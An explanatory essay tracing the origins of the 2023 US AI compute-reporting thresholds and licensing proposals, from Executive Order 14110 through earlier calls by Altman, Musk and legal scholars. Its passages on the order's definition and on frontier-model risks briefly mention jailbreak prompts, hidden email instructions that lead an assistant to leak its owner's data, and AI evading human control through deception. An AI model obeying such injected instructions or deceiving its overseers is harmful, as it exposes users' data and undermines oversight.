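# Where the 2023 compute thresholds and AI licensing proposals came from

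## What did the 2023 proposals ask for?

Compute thresholds and licensing are two ways for a government to regulate an artificial intelligence model itself, regardless of how people later use it. A compute threshold is a stated amount of computing power, or "compute", above which the developer has a legal duty. A licensing rule requires the developer to get permission from a public body. Both ideas entered public policy within a year of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) included a compute threshold for reporting, but licensing remained a proposal.

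The licensing idea reached the general public on 16 May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license the most capable AI efforts (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). The Philadelphia Inquirer reported the call for a regulator the same day in *ChatGPT chief says artificial intelligence should be regulated* (2023).

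| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 16 May 2023 | Altman testifies to the Senate subcommittee |
| 30 October 2023 | President Joe Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| 26 January 2024 | The Department of Commerce sends AI developers a compulsory survey |
| 11 September 2024 | Commerce proposes a rule for quarterly reports |
| 20 January 2025 | President Donald Trump revokes the order |

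### Section 4.2 of the executive order

The reporting duties in Executive Order 14110 are in section 4.2, which gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence (Federal Register, 2023). Most of the order dealt with other matters, including civil rights, privacy and support for workers.

One of the order's duties applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a potential dual-use foundation model. A foundation model is trained on broad data, and developers can adapt it to many tasks. The order classed one as "dual-use" if it had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and a wide range of applications, and if it performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public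 health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws for cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model with such capabilities met the definition even if safeguards blocked users from reaching them.

These companies had to keep the government informed about their current and planned training runs and the security around them. They had to report who owned and held the model's weights, the parameters stored in a file that someone could copy or steal, and how they protected that file. They also had to report how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to include the results of any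 red-team tests they had already chosen to run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of AI to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

Nothing in section 4.2 required companies to get the government's permission. A company could report that its model had done alarmingly well on a biological weapons test and release the model the next day, and the section gave officials no power to stop the release.

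Separately, any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power, even if the owner trained no models.

The order left the exact scope to the Secretary of Commerce, who was to define the technical conditions and update them regularly. Default figures applied in the meantime:

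| What had to be reported | Default line | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| A model | More than 10^26 operations in training | None |
| A model using mainly biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training | None |
| A computing cluster | Theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI | Machines in a single data centre, with networking of over 100 gigabits per second |

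Section 4.2 also required the Secretary to propose rules making American cloud companies report any foreign customer who rented their computing power to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. By default, a model met this description if its training run needed more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster that met the reporting criteria above. A run of the same size spread over several smaller sites would not have counted.

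### Reporting, registration and licensing

Suppose a company plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations. Under a reporting duty, it tells the government and proceeds. Under registration, the company or its model must also appear on an official list, but the official who keeps the list does not decide whether the model is safe enough to exist. Under licensing, the company must wait for an agency's approval, and the agency can later revoke the licence.

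The last of these, licensing, requires far more institutional setup. *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, said it would need a dedicated agency, clear eligibility criteria and standards for evaluating models before they reach the market, which would take months, if not years, to establish. The brief also warned that licensing could burden developers with few resources and leave the market to a handful of rich companies, but it found many of the same problems in the weaker instruments. The full article behind the brief, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), examined auditing alongside disclosure, registration and licensing. Auditing lets a government have outsiders inspect a developer without requiring the developer to get a licence.

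Reporting was quick by comparison because an existing department could send out a questionnaire under an existing law. Commerce did so 88 days after Biden signed the order. Its proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) would have replaced that single survey with quarterly reports on each quarter's activities and those planned for the following six months. Trump then revoked the order and dozens of others on his first day back in office, as the White House told Congress in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

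### Operations and operations per second

These figures are in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps, such as a multiplication, on numbers that the computer stores in a form of scientific notation. The order also counted integer operations, which are steps on whole numbers, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by switching to whole-number arithmetic.

Training compute is a total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), while the power of a chip or cluster is a rate, measured in FLOP per second. The two differ as distance differs from speed. Section 4.2 used a total for models and a rate for clusters, and the abbreviation "FLOPs" can stand for either. In the discussion of *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs, use FLOP or FLOP/s instead*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a contributor who had worked on measuring training compute complained that readers often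 mistook the totals for a measure of performance.

An Associated Press story from September 2024 made the same mistake with the order. The story, which ABC News ran as *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, gave the model threshold as 10^26 operations per second, or 100 septillion "calculations each second". The H100, the Nvidia chip behind many recent large training runs, has a peak speed close to 10^15 FLOP per second in the usual 16-bit number format, according to *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the European Commission's research service. No existing machine can perform 10^26 operations in one second, which would take about a hundred billion H100s.

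The cluster threshold was a rate, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. Erben and colleagues date the first installation of that size to July 2024, nine months after the order, when the company xAI reached it in Memphis. But the number of chips depends on the number format, which the order did not specify. An H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so about 50,000 would be enough.

A cluster exactly at the reporting threshold, running at its theoretical peak, would need a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs typically achieve 20% to 60% of the peak, so the job would take about 19 to 58 days. Any cluster large enough to be reported could therefore train a reportable model within weeks.

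Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that reaching the compute threshold for models would cost around $70 million in chip time. He assumed H100s at $2 an hour, 8-bit arithmetic and 40% efficiency. Adding 50% for bugs and failed runs brought the total to about $104 million.

### Estimating a model's training compute

A developer can estimate the total before training starts, which matters for a duty that covers planned runs. For language models the usual rule is

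C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training text. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a paper on tasks that larger models do worse, credits the approximation to work by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020.

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter needed to train on each token. The model first makes a prediction, called the forward pass, in which each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of training compute, counts such a pair as two FLOP, so the forward pass takes about 2N FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust every parameter to improve the prediction, takes about twice as many, or 4N. Training therefore takes about 6N FLOP per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

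Take Qwen3-8B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data in many languages, lists it with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP

This is less than a fiftieth of the order's main threshold of 10^26 operations. A model with a trillion parameters would have to train on nearly 17 trillion tokens to reach that threshold.

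The rule leaves out some of the arithmetic, mainly the part that grows with the length of the texts, but the omission is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compared the rule's estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. Both figures are well under 10^26. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and for these N should include only the active parameters.

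The formula also shows how low the biological threshold was. The *ÜberWeb* table puts the training compute of Llama-3.2-3B, a text model with only 3 billion parameters, at 1.6 × 10^23 operations, so a model of the same size trained on DNA or protein sequences could cross the 10^23 threshold. But to count as a dual-use foundation model under the order, a model needed at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses, and a specialised biology model may well lack that range. The default threshold applied to "any model" above the figure, while the duty to report applied to developers of dual-use foundation models. The order did not settle which provision governed a small biological model.

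### Purpose, instrument, trigger and legal basis

Such a policy has four parts, any of which may have been old in 2023 while the others were new. The purpose is the harm the policy is meant to prevent or the good it is meant to secure. The instrument is what the government requires people to do. The trigger is the fact that makes the requirement apply to a particular person or company, and the legal basis is the government's power to impose it.

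Section 4.2 required reports, with the stated purpose of helping to "ensure and verify" the supply of safe, reliable and effective AI, including for national defence. The default reporting threshold for most models was 10^26 operations, and the legal basis for the developers' reports was the Defense Production Act. Altman instead proposed requiring a licence for AI above a level of capability that nobody had yet defined. This had no existing legal basis, because Congress would first have had to create the licensing agency.

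Here, an idea counts as "ready-made" only if its purpose, instrument, trigger and legal basis were all on paper by the end of November 2022. Dating an idea by its oldest part would take section 4.2 back to 1950 and make almost any regulation look ancient, while dating it by its newest part would make almost any regulation look improvised. Where only some of the four parts were on paper by then, the useful question is which ones people still had to work out in the eleven months before Biden signed the order.

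An earlier document that resembles a later policy may not be its source, because two people can independently think of counting operations. Showing influence takes further evidence, such as a citation, a shared author or a participant's own account.

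## What did technology leaders ask of governments between 2014 and 2022?

When Sam Altman asked the Senate for an AI agency in May 2023, he was repeating a request from 2015. Other technology leaders had called for regulation too. Altman and Elon Musk were worried about future machines that might exceed human intelligence, while Microsoft and Google were mostly concerned with technology already in use, such as facial recognition.

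Musk, who runs the car company Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, raised the subject of regulation while answering an audience question at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) conference on 24 October 2014. He guessed that AI was humanity's biggest existential threat and said he was "increasingly inclined to think that there should be some regulatory oversight", as Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported. He said the oversight might be national and international and would stop people from doing "something very foolish", but he did not describe a rule or a regulator. By then, Musk, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher had together invested $40 million in Vicarious, a company trying to build an artificial brain.

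### Altman's 2015 post

Altman made a much fuller proposal in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, a 2015 blog post. He was then president of Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, and OpenAI did not yet exist. He wanted the United States and all other governments to regulate the development of "superhuman machine intelligence", although he thought it was probably decades away. Regulation had to cover both deliberate misuse, such as wrecking financial markets or air traffic control, and accidents in which the machine behaved unpredictably. He wrote that a new agency would have to do the regulating because the technology industry no longer trusted the government.

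Regulators would follow progress by looking around the world for groups that seemed to be training such a machine or getting help from one. Companies working on the technology would also periodically show regulators what their systems could do, but would not have to explain how the systems worked.

These demonstrations are the part of the post most similar to the 2023 red-team reports. But a company can only demonstrate a system it has already built, whereas section 4.2 of the executive order also covered planned training runs.

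Altman next proposed safeguards during development. "Beyond a certain checkpoint", governments could require developers to work only on computers cut off from outside networks. They could also require a person to step in before each new round of a program's self-improvement, and third parties to review parts of the code. Altman was not very optimistic that any of this would work, except against accidental errors, because he thought people would always be the weak link.

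He did not say what the checkpoint was or how to recognise it. It could have been a test result, a budget or an amount of computing power, so a company reading the post could not have known whether the safeguards would apply to its project.

The post mentions computing power only in a footnote about guessing when superhuman machines might arrive. Altman told readers to assume that the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and that the average neuron fires five times a second. They could then estimate when a computer would be able to simulate that activity. Multiplying the two numbers gives 5 × 10^14 signals per second, which is a speed, not a total amount of computation used in training. If simulating each signal took one operation, a single H100 chip would be fast enough. Nothing in the footnote connects this estimate to the checkpoint.

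The rest of the post was more speculative. Altman proposed requiring the first superhuman machine to follow rules against harming humanity, and it could detect rival machines but not act against them. He acknowledged that nobody knew how to build such rules into a machine. He also wanted governments to give generous research funding to groups that complied, especially those working on safety.

He expected most investors and large companies to obey the rules because they would not want to break major laws. As a precedent, he cited SILEX, a laser method of enriching uranium, where the government had classified knowledge that private developers produced. He did not name a law that would give the new agency its powers. He also did not propose licensing, which would require developers to get permission to train or release a model.

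Altman predicted that readers would find all this "not nearly specific enough" and agreed with them, but he wanted to start a conversation. VentureBeat covered the post the day it appeared and noted that he had set no date for the rules.

At the end, Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts, "especially" Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Two of the others were Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The acknowledgement is good evidence that these three knew of the proposals in 2015, but it does not show that they agreed with them or which passages they changed.

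Altman also considered an open letter to the US government. Musk's court complaint against OpenAI, republished by HackerNoon, alleges that Altman asked him to help draft one in early March 2015. In June, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told Musk that the "regulation letter" should wait until the AI laboratory they were planning had started, when he could release it as the thoughts of someone already doing the work. He offered to leave Musk's name off, and Musk replied that he agreed with everything.

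### Musk and the governors

On 15 July 2017 Musk spoke to more than 30 state governors in Providence, Rhode Island, and made a longer argument than he had at MIT. According to The Singju Post's transcript, *The Future The World & Technology*, he said that governments usually regulate an industry after a series of disasters and years of resistance from companies. He said this had been bearable with cars, aircraft and medicines because their failures harmed individuals and not society as a whole. But he argued that AI threatened civilisation itself, so rules that followed the first disaster would come too late. He also said that companies could not slow down by themselves, because a competitor would crush any that did. Regulators would therefore have to make all of them pause until the regulators were "convinced that it's safe to proceed".

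Taken literally, this was licensing, but Musk did not use the word, and he asked for much less when the governors pressed him. John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked how leaders should tackle such a large problem, and Musk told him to start by learning as much as possible. Doug Ducey of Arizona said he still did not understand what regulations Musk had in mind "beyond slow down". Ducey added that if someone invented a colourless, odourless, explosive gas, people would want to ban it, and then nobody would have natural gas. Musk answered that the government should create a standard regulatory agency, which would first "gain insight" into AI activity and later write rules for public safety.

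On a Tesla earnings call in August, Musk distinguished more clearly between insight and oversight. He said the government should at least have insight before it decided on rules. He was not asking anyone to stop developing AI, according to Korosec (2017), in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*.

Musk's proposed agency, which would collect information before making rules, resembles what the Department of Commerce began doing in January 2024. But he did not say what companies should disclose, how often they should disclose it, or how to tell which AI projects were large enough to matter, and a civil servant would have needed those details to start.

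Even so, Hickenlooper said he had thought about Musk's warning more than anything else from the meeting, and he suggested that governors from both parties could work through possible solutions (KPBS, *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2017). The Future of Life Institute (2017), a think tank, wanted to set aside the argument about whether regulation was good or bad and first help policymakers understand AI. This was close to the "insight" Musk had called for, but it did not include his proposed agency.

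### The objections in 2017

Zuckerberg gave the most famous reply. In a live broadcast, he called talk of doomsday "pretty irresponsible", though he agreed that people should be careful about what they build and how others will use it (Lui, 2017, *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up ‘Doomsday Scenarios’*). Musk responded on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited" (Fortune, 2017). They were arguing about how dangerous AI might become, which did little to clarify what an agency should do.

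Researchers were more useful critics. In Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*, the robotics pioneer Rodney Brooks said that the people who gave such warnings did not work in AI themselves, and suggested discussing the regulation of Tesla's self-driving system instead. In an interview reproduced in *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017), he argued that a regulation is pointless unless it changes something in the world, and he asked Musk to name the behaviour that should change. Musk's later talk of insight only partly answers this. A duty to report does change what companies do, but somebody still has to decide which companies must report and what they must include.

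Other experts disagreed about the timing. *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* (Scharping, 2017) collected several of their answers. Martin Ford, who writes about robots and jobs, took the danger seriously but put it at least 30 to 50 years away, and he feared that immediate restrictions would help China. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales had surveyed 300 AI researchers, most of whom expected machines as smart as humans to take at least another 50 years. Walsh still wanted governments to start regulating immediately, both the "stupid AI" of 2017, including biased algorithms and autonomous weapons, and the companies gathering people's medical data.

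Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Scharping that AI needed regulation "like the Pacific ocean needs global warming", and he opposed a new regulatory body. By September he had softened a little. In *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (Etzioni, 2017), he still called Musk an alarmist but accepted that there were valid concerns about AI's effects on weapons, jobs and privacy.

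The forecasts now look wrong, and so does the argument that governments had decades before they needed to act, but Brooks's complaint about vagueness did not depend on a forecast.

### Microsoft and Google

A year later, Microsoft made a narrower and more practical request. Its president, Brad Smith, published the blog post *Facial recognition technology* (2018) on 13 July, after a public row over the company's contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Smith asked Congress to appoint a bipartisan commission of experts and suggested questions for it to start from, such as whether a person should have to review the police's use of facial recognition, whether shops should have to put up a notice when they use it, and whether companies should need consent before they collect images of people's faces. He returned to the subject in December at an event held by the think tank Brookings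 (2018).

Almost all of Smith's questions were about who may use the technology and under what conditions. But he also wrote that Microsoft could control its own facial recognition service fairly easily, while it was harder to control customers who rented its general computing infrastructure and built their own. The executive order later addressed rented computing through planned reports on cloud companies' foreign customers. Smith did not suggest such reports and said only that the distinction would need consideration.

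Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, made a broader appeal in the Financial Times in January 2020. In *Why Google thinks we need to regulate AI*, Pichai (2020) wrote that there was "no question" that AI needed regulation, and that the only question was how. He proposed relying heavily on existing law. The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, could serve as a foundation, and the rules for medical devices were a good starting point for AI heart monitors. Self-driving cars would need new rules. Rules would differ by sector, and regulators would weigh the possible harms against the benefits. IBM proposed a similar approach, which it called "precision regulation".

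Pichai spoke in Brussels a few weeks before the EU was due to publish its plans, and an early draft already included binding requirements for "high-risk sectors" such as healthcare and transport, according to Drozdiak (2020) in *‘A.I. needs to be regulated:’ Google CEO calls for coordinated U.S.-EU rules*. His speech therefore cannot have prompted those requirements. In the United States, Congress had not created the agency that Musk and Altman wanted, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google’s Sundar Pichai is the latest tech titan to embrace regulation* (2020) reported that Trump administration officials favoured lighter regulation.

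### Did the calls prepare the ground for 2023?

There is a good case that the 2023 proposal for an AI agency grew out of these earlier requests. Altman called for an agency in writing in 2015 and again before the Senate in 2023, which is stronger evidence of a link than similar proposals from two unconnected people would be. Altman and Musk had also both argued that governments should find out what developers were doing before harm occurred. The same reasoning supports the reporting duties in section 4.2 of the order, although none of these statements shows that the order's drafters got it from Altman or Musk.

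The compute threshold does not appear in these statements. Altman gave a purpose for regulation and suggested several instruments, but he did not define the checkpoint that would trigger them or identify a legal basis. Musk offered even less. Pichai could point to existing laws, but they dealt with personal data and particular products and gave governments no reason to ask how much computing power had gone into a model. Officials who read all these statements in early 2023 would have found reasons to act and a few suggestions about how, but they would still have had to decide which models to cover and under what law.

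Critics also suspected the motives of executives who called for regulation. The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote that technology executives were embracing regulation as long as it was on their own terms, and that they had a financial reason to want rivals bound by the same rules. TNW's *Sundar Pichai offers a cryptic warning against over-regulating AI* (2020) called Pichai's article a "preemptive strike". Google had a lot at stake in Brussels. During the same visit, Pichai was due to meet Margrethe Vestager, the competition chief who had fined the company more than €8 billion and now also oversaw the AI plans.

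Smith argued openly that if Microsoft held back and its competitors did not, governments would buy facial recognition from them instead. This gave Microsoft a commercial interest in common rules, and it is also a sound reason for having them.

The evidence against Musk is thinner. CBS News' *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* reports that he privately discussed direct car sales, which mattered to Tesla, with governors at the 2017 meeting, but that has no obvious connection with AI. The June 2015 email shows that Altman thought about how a call for regulation would look coming from the head of a new laboratory. It does not show that his concern about AI was insincere, and he had published the post before that laboratory existed. His proposal to fund groups that complied could still have benefited OpenAI later. In 2023, opponents of licensing similarly charged that established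 companies would shape the rules to keep out newcomers.

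## Where did the idea of licensing AI developers come from?

Legal scholars were proposing agencies for AI years before Altman asked the Senate for one. Four proposals from 2014 to 2019 ranged from a purely advisory office to a regulator that could keep a product off the market. None of them required approval based on a model's size.

### Four designs from 2014 to 2019

The most modest proposal was *The case for a federal robotics commission* (2014), written for Brookings by Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington. Calo began with a scare over Toyota cars that seemed to accelerate by themselves. The federal road safety agency lacked the expertise to check the cars' software, so it turned to NASA, which found no electronic fault. Calo thought the government could not keep borrowing NASA's engineers. He proposed a small Federal Robotics Commission of engineers and lawyers,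 which would fund research, file briefs in court cases and advise other agencies on subjects such as drones, driverless cars and trading algorithms.

Calo's proposed commission would not have licensed anybody. He thought it was far too early for an enforcement agency, so his proposal gave companies no duties and needed no rule for when duties would apply. But he wanted the "kernel" of a body that could regulate robotics later, if robotics became as important as cars or railways.

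Matthew Scherer, a lawyer in private practice, quoted Musk's 2014 remarks at MIT in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) and then outlined an Artificial Intelligence Development Act, under which a new agency would certify AI systems as safe. Companies could still sell uncertified systems, but anyone harmed by one could recover full damages from any company in the chain, from the developer to the operator, without proving negligence. Victims of a certified system would have to prove negligence, and the agency would pay them from a fund if every company involved was insolvent.

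To get a certificate, a developer would run safety tests and give the agency the results and the complete source code. The agency would then do its own testing and could certify a system for use only in certain settings. The scheme would cover AI that companies offered for commercial sale or use, whatever its size. Scherer left the definition of AI to the agency, subject to the legislature's approval, because even experts did not agree on one.

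This plan mentions computing power only in its provisions on testing. Developers could test uncertified systems without facing the stricter liability if they followed the agency's rules for keeping tests contained. Scherer suggested that these rules might forbid tests on networked computers, on robots, or on "systems above a certain threshold of computational power". The suggestion appeared in a law journal six years before ChatGPT. But Scherer gave no figure, seems to have meant the machine's power rather than the total computation used in training, and did not use the threshold to decide who needed a certificate.

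Scherer did not let the agency ban unsafe products, because he thought this would stifle innovation. He accepted that a catastrophic risk might justify a process as strict as the one for medicines. A year later, Andrew Tutt proposed something close to that in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). Tutt, a Justice Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, modeled his proposal on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a medicine. He credited Calo's influence but argued for regulating algorithms whether or not they controlled robots.

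Tutt's reason was that machine-learning systems fail in ways that nobody can easily predict or explain. When IBM's Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, it answered "Toronto" to a question about American cities, and its engineers could offer only guesses about why. Courts would struggle to decide whether such an error was a fault at all, and then whose fault it was. Tutt therefore wanted an expert agency to examine the riskiest algorithms before anyone sold them. He suggested sorting algorithms into five types:

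| Type | Tutt's nickname | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White box | Follows fixed instructions |
| 1 | Grey box | Not fully fixed, but easy to predict and explain |
| 2 | Black box | Difficult or impossible to predict or explain |
| 3 | Sentient | Can pass a Turing test, having matched or exceeded human intelligence |
| 4 | Singularity | Can repeatedly improve itself |

The agency could require approval only for certain algorithms in certain uses and ignore the great majority. For a self-driving car, the developer might have to show with 95% confidence that the car would be in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. The agency could also approve a cruise-control algorithm only for motorways and punish anyone who sold it for city streets.

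Tutt's trigger thus depended on both an algorithm's characteristics and its intended use. This works for a car, whose accidents an agency can count, but less well for a general-purpose language model. The model's developer cannot list all the uses customers will find for it, and each use would need its own measure of safety.

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, proposed that governments license private regulators rather than AI developers. These regulators, which could be companies or non-profits, would compete for customers, and AI companies would have to buy the services of one of them. The government would set the results each regulator had to achieve and check that it achieved them. A later version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), gave social media platforms,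 banks, vehicle makers and employers as examples of those a government might require to buy these services. The requirement would depend on which industries the government chose, with no special treatment for the largest models.

Anyone drafting a licensing law at the end of 2022 could therefore have borrowed an agency, an application process, a set of tests and the outline of a statute. They would still have needed a rule for identifying a powerful general-purpose model before anyone had decided what to use it for.

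### The hearing of 16 May 2023

In his opening statement to the Senate subcommittee, Altman suggested licensing and testing requirements for the development and release of models "above a threshold of capabilities", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, drew a comparison with nuclear power, saying that nobody can simply decide to build a plant because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to license it. Altman agreed that AI tools should need a licence too, and that the agency should be able to take it away.

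Later in the hearing, Altman said that a compute threshold would be the easiest to use, although it would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a list of capabilities, which he thought would be more accurate but harder to write. Unlike training compute, a model's capabilities may be unknown until the company has built and tested it, so a licence for *development* that depended on capabilities would require someone to predict them.

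Altman also told Senator Richard Durbin that the United States could set standards for other countries because of the chip supply chain, the small number of competitive processors and American power over the companies involved.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, wanted independent scientists to examine systems before wide release, in something like a clinical trial. He also called for a Cabinet-level organisation and suggested an international one. *Overview of the First U.S. Senate Hearing on the Oversight of A.I.*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes his proposal as a safety review board like the FDA, with a separate agency to monitor AI.

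Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, disagreed with both men. She asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the uses that could do most harm. When Graham asked whether there should be a new agency, she answered, "I don't think so," but she conceded that some tools might need a licence. Graham was openly impatient with her. The law firm Pillsbury counted Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the senators who, like Graham, supported a federal AI agency.

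None of this shows that the witnesses drew on legal scholarship. Altman cited none in his opening statement or his exchange with Graham. The speakers' examples were existing institutions: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the International Atomic Energy Agency and CERN, the European physics laboratory. Marcus came closest to Tutt, but the FDA is such an obvious example of approval before sale that both could easily have chosen it independently. Commentators made the connection explicit. The R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* discussed the two ideas together, and the AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* included Tutt's article in its account of who had been discussing an FDA for AI.

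### The case for regulating frontier models

The fullest argument for treating the most capable models differently appeared in July 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) had 24 authors from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although being listed as an author did not imply agreement with the whole paper. It defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, and explained why rules for particular uses, like those Montgomery wanted, would miss some of those risks.

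"Frontier AI Regulation" called one difficulty the unexpected capabilities problem. A model's average error falls fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, can improve suddenly. Researchers disputed how real these jumps were, as the paper acknowledged. Users also find new abilities after release by asking a model to reason step by step or connecting it to a search engine. Developers can't test every possible task, so they may release a model with a dangerous ability without knowing it.

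The deployment safety problem is that safeguards on a released model can fail. People find prompts that get around a model's refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email, and an AI assistant that reads it may follow them and send out its owner's private data. Many useful abilities can also cause harm. For example, a model that can write a company's newsletter can also write propaganda.

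The final problem is proliferation. The most advanced models then cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. Meta gave researchers controlled access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites. Rules that apply to hospitals or banks will not stop criminals who have a copy of a model.

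Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulation had to begin during development. They proposed three building blocks for it:

- a process for writing safety standards, with experts, companies and civil society taking part;
- ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, such as registration, compulsory reports, audits and protection for whistleblowers;
- ways to make developers follow the standards, from voluntary certification to fines and licences.

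Licensing was only one option within the last of these, and the paper was more cautious about it than Altman had sounded in his testimony. A government could require a licence to release a model widely, as it does for medicines. It could also require one to develop the model, because thieves might steal the weights before release and companies often use a new model internally first. There were precedents for controlling research. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate, and American laboratories must register before handling certain dangerous germs and toxins. But the paper considered licensing justified only for the riskiest activities, where other methods seemed inadequate, and warned that it could overburden developers of the models that existed in 2023.

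The paper also proposed that if safety tests showed a model posed severe risks that safeguards could not reliably reduce, the developer should not release it, should protect it from theft and should consider deleting it. An agency could make these steps a condition of a licence, but a developer could also adopt them voluntarily.

Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their definition was not precise enough for regulation. It covered models that *could* be dangerous, so somebody would have to judge a model's danger to know whether the law applied, and there was no reliable way to do that before training. Some of the group would have preferred to cover any project that pushed beyond existing capabilities, perhaps by using more computing power than any model already in use. An appendix discussed a fixed compute threshold as another option but did not recommend it.

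The rule missing from the earlier legal designs was still missing in July 2023, though the candidates for it were much clearer. Beliefs about how people build AI had changed. In 2016 Scherer had doubted that licensing would suit AI, partly because research might need little physical infrastructure and involve scattered people whom officials would struggle to find. Anderljung and colleagues instead assumed that the most capable models would continue to need vast resources. They acknowledged that if millions of people could build such models, governments might do better to regulate uses and strengthen defences.

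This paper, or a source close to it, probably influenced the executive order issued three months later. Three of the paper's four examples of dangerous capabilities (weapons, cyberattacks and evading human control "through means of deception") appear in the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, the last in almost the same words. The order left out the fourth, personalised disinformation.

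Some of the people involved also had links to the earlier proposals. Hadfield was one of the 24, and Clark and Luke Muehlhauser gave feedback. Altman had thanked Muehlhauser for reading his 2015 post, and Scherer had thanked him for comments on the 2016 article. These acknowledgements show that a few people followed the subject for years, but not that anyone took the licensing idea from Scherer, whose proposed agency would not have issued compulsory licences.

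The public may also have been ready for licensing. Anderljung and colleagues cited a poll from January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT's release, in which 52% of Americans supported FDA-style approval for certain AI systems.

### Objections to licensing

The most common complaint, made in the Stanford brief, is that licensing favours rich companies. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that these companies can also survive a delay, while start-ups and university laboratories often cannot. An agency may also come to depend on the industry for expertise and begin to adopt its views, which political scientists call regulatory capture.

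To address both dangers, Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies for smaller developers, waiting periods before former officials could work for companies they had regulated, and rules that rotated staff between roles. These measures would help with costs and conflicts of interest but would do less about expertise, because so many of the people who understood the newest models worked for the companies that built them. Anderljung and colleagues also recommended that governments invest in hiring such people, which is sensible but would take time.

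The capture argument often comes with a suspicion about motives. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript* that Altman and Microsoft's Brad Smith were among the executives who urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach at a Senate hearing in May 2025. This is hard to reconcile with the view that Altman's 2023 request came purely from fear of the technology, or with the view that it was a plan to shut out competitors, since OpenAI still had plenty of them.

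Licensing is especially difficult for open models, because anyone can download their weights. An agency can withdraw permission from a company that runs a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied, so a cautious agency would have reason to refuse open release whenever it was unsure. Anderljung and colleagues called open release an important public good, but compared holding back a dangerous model to security researchers keeping a software flaw secret until the software's maker has fixed it.

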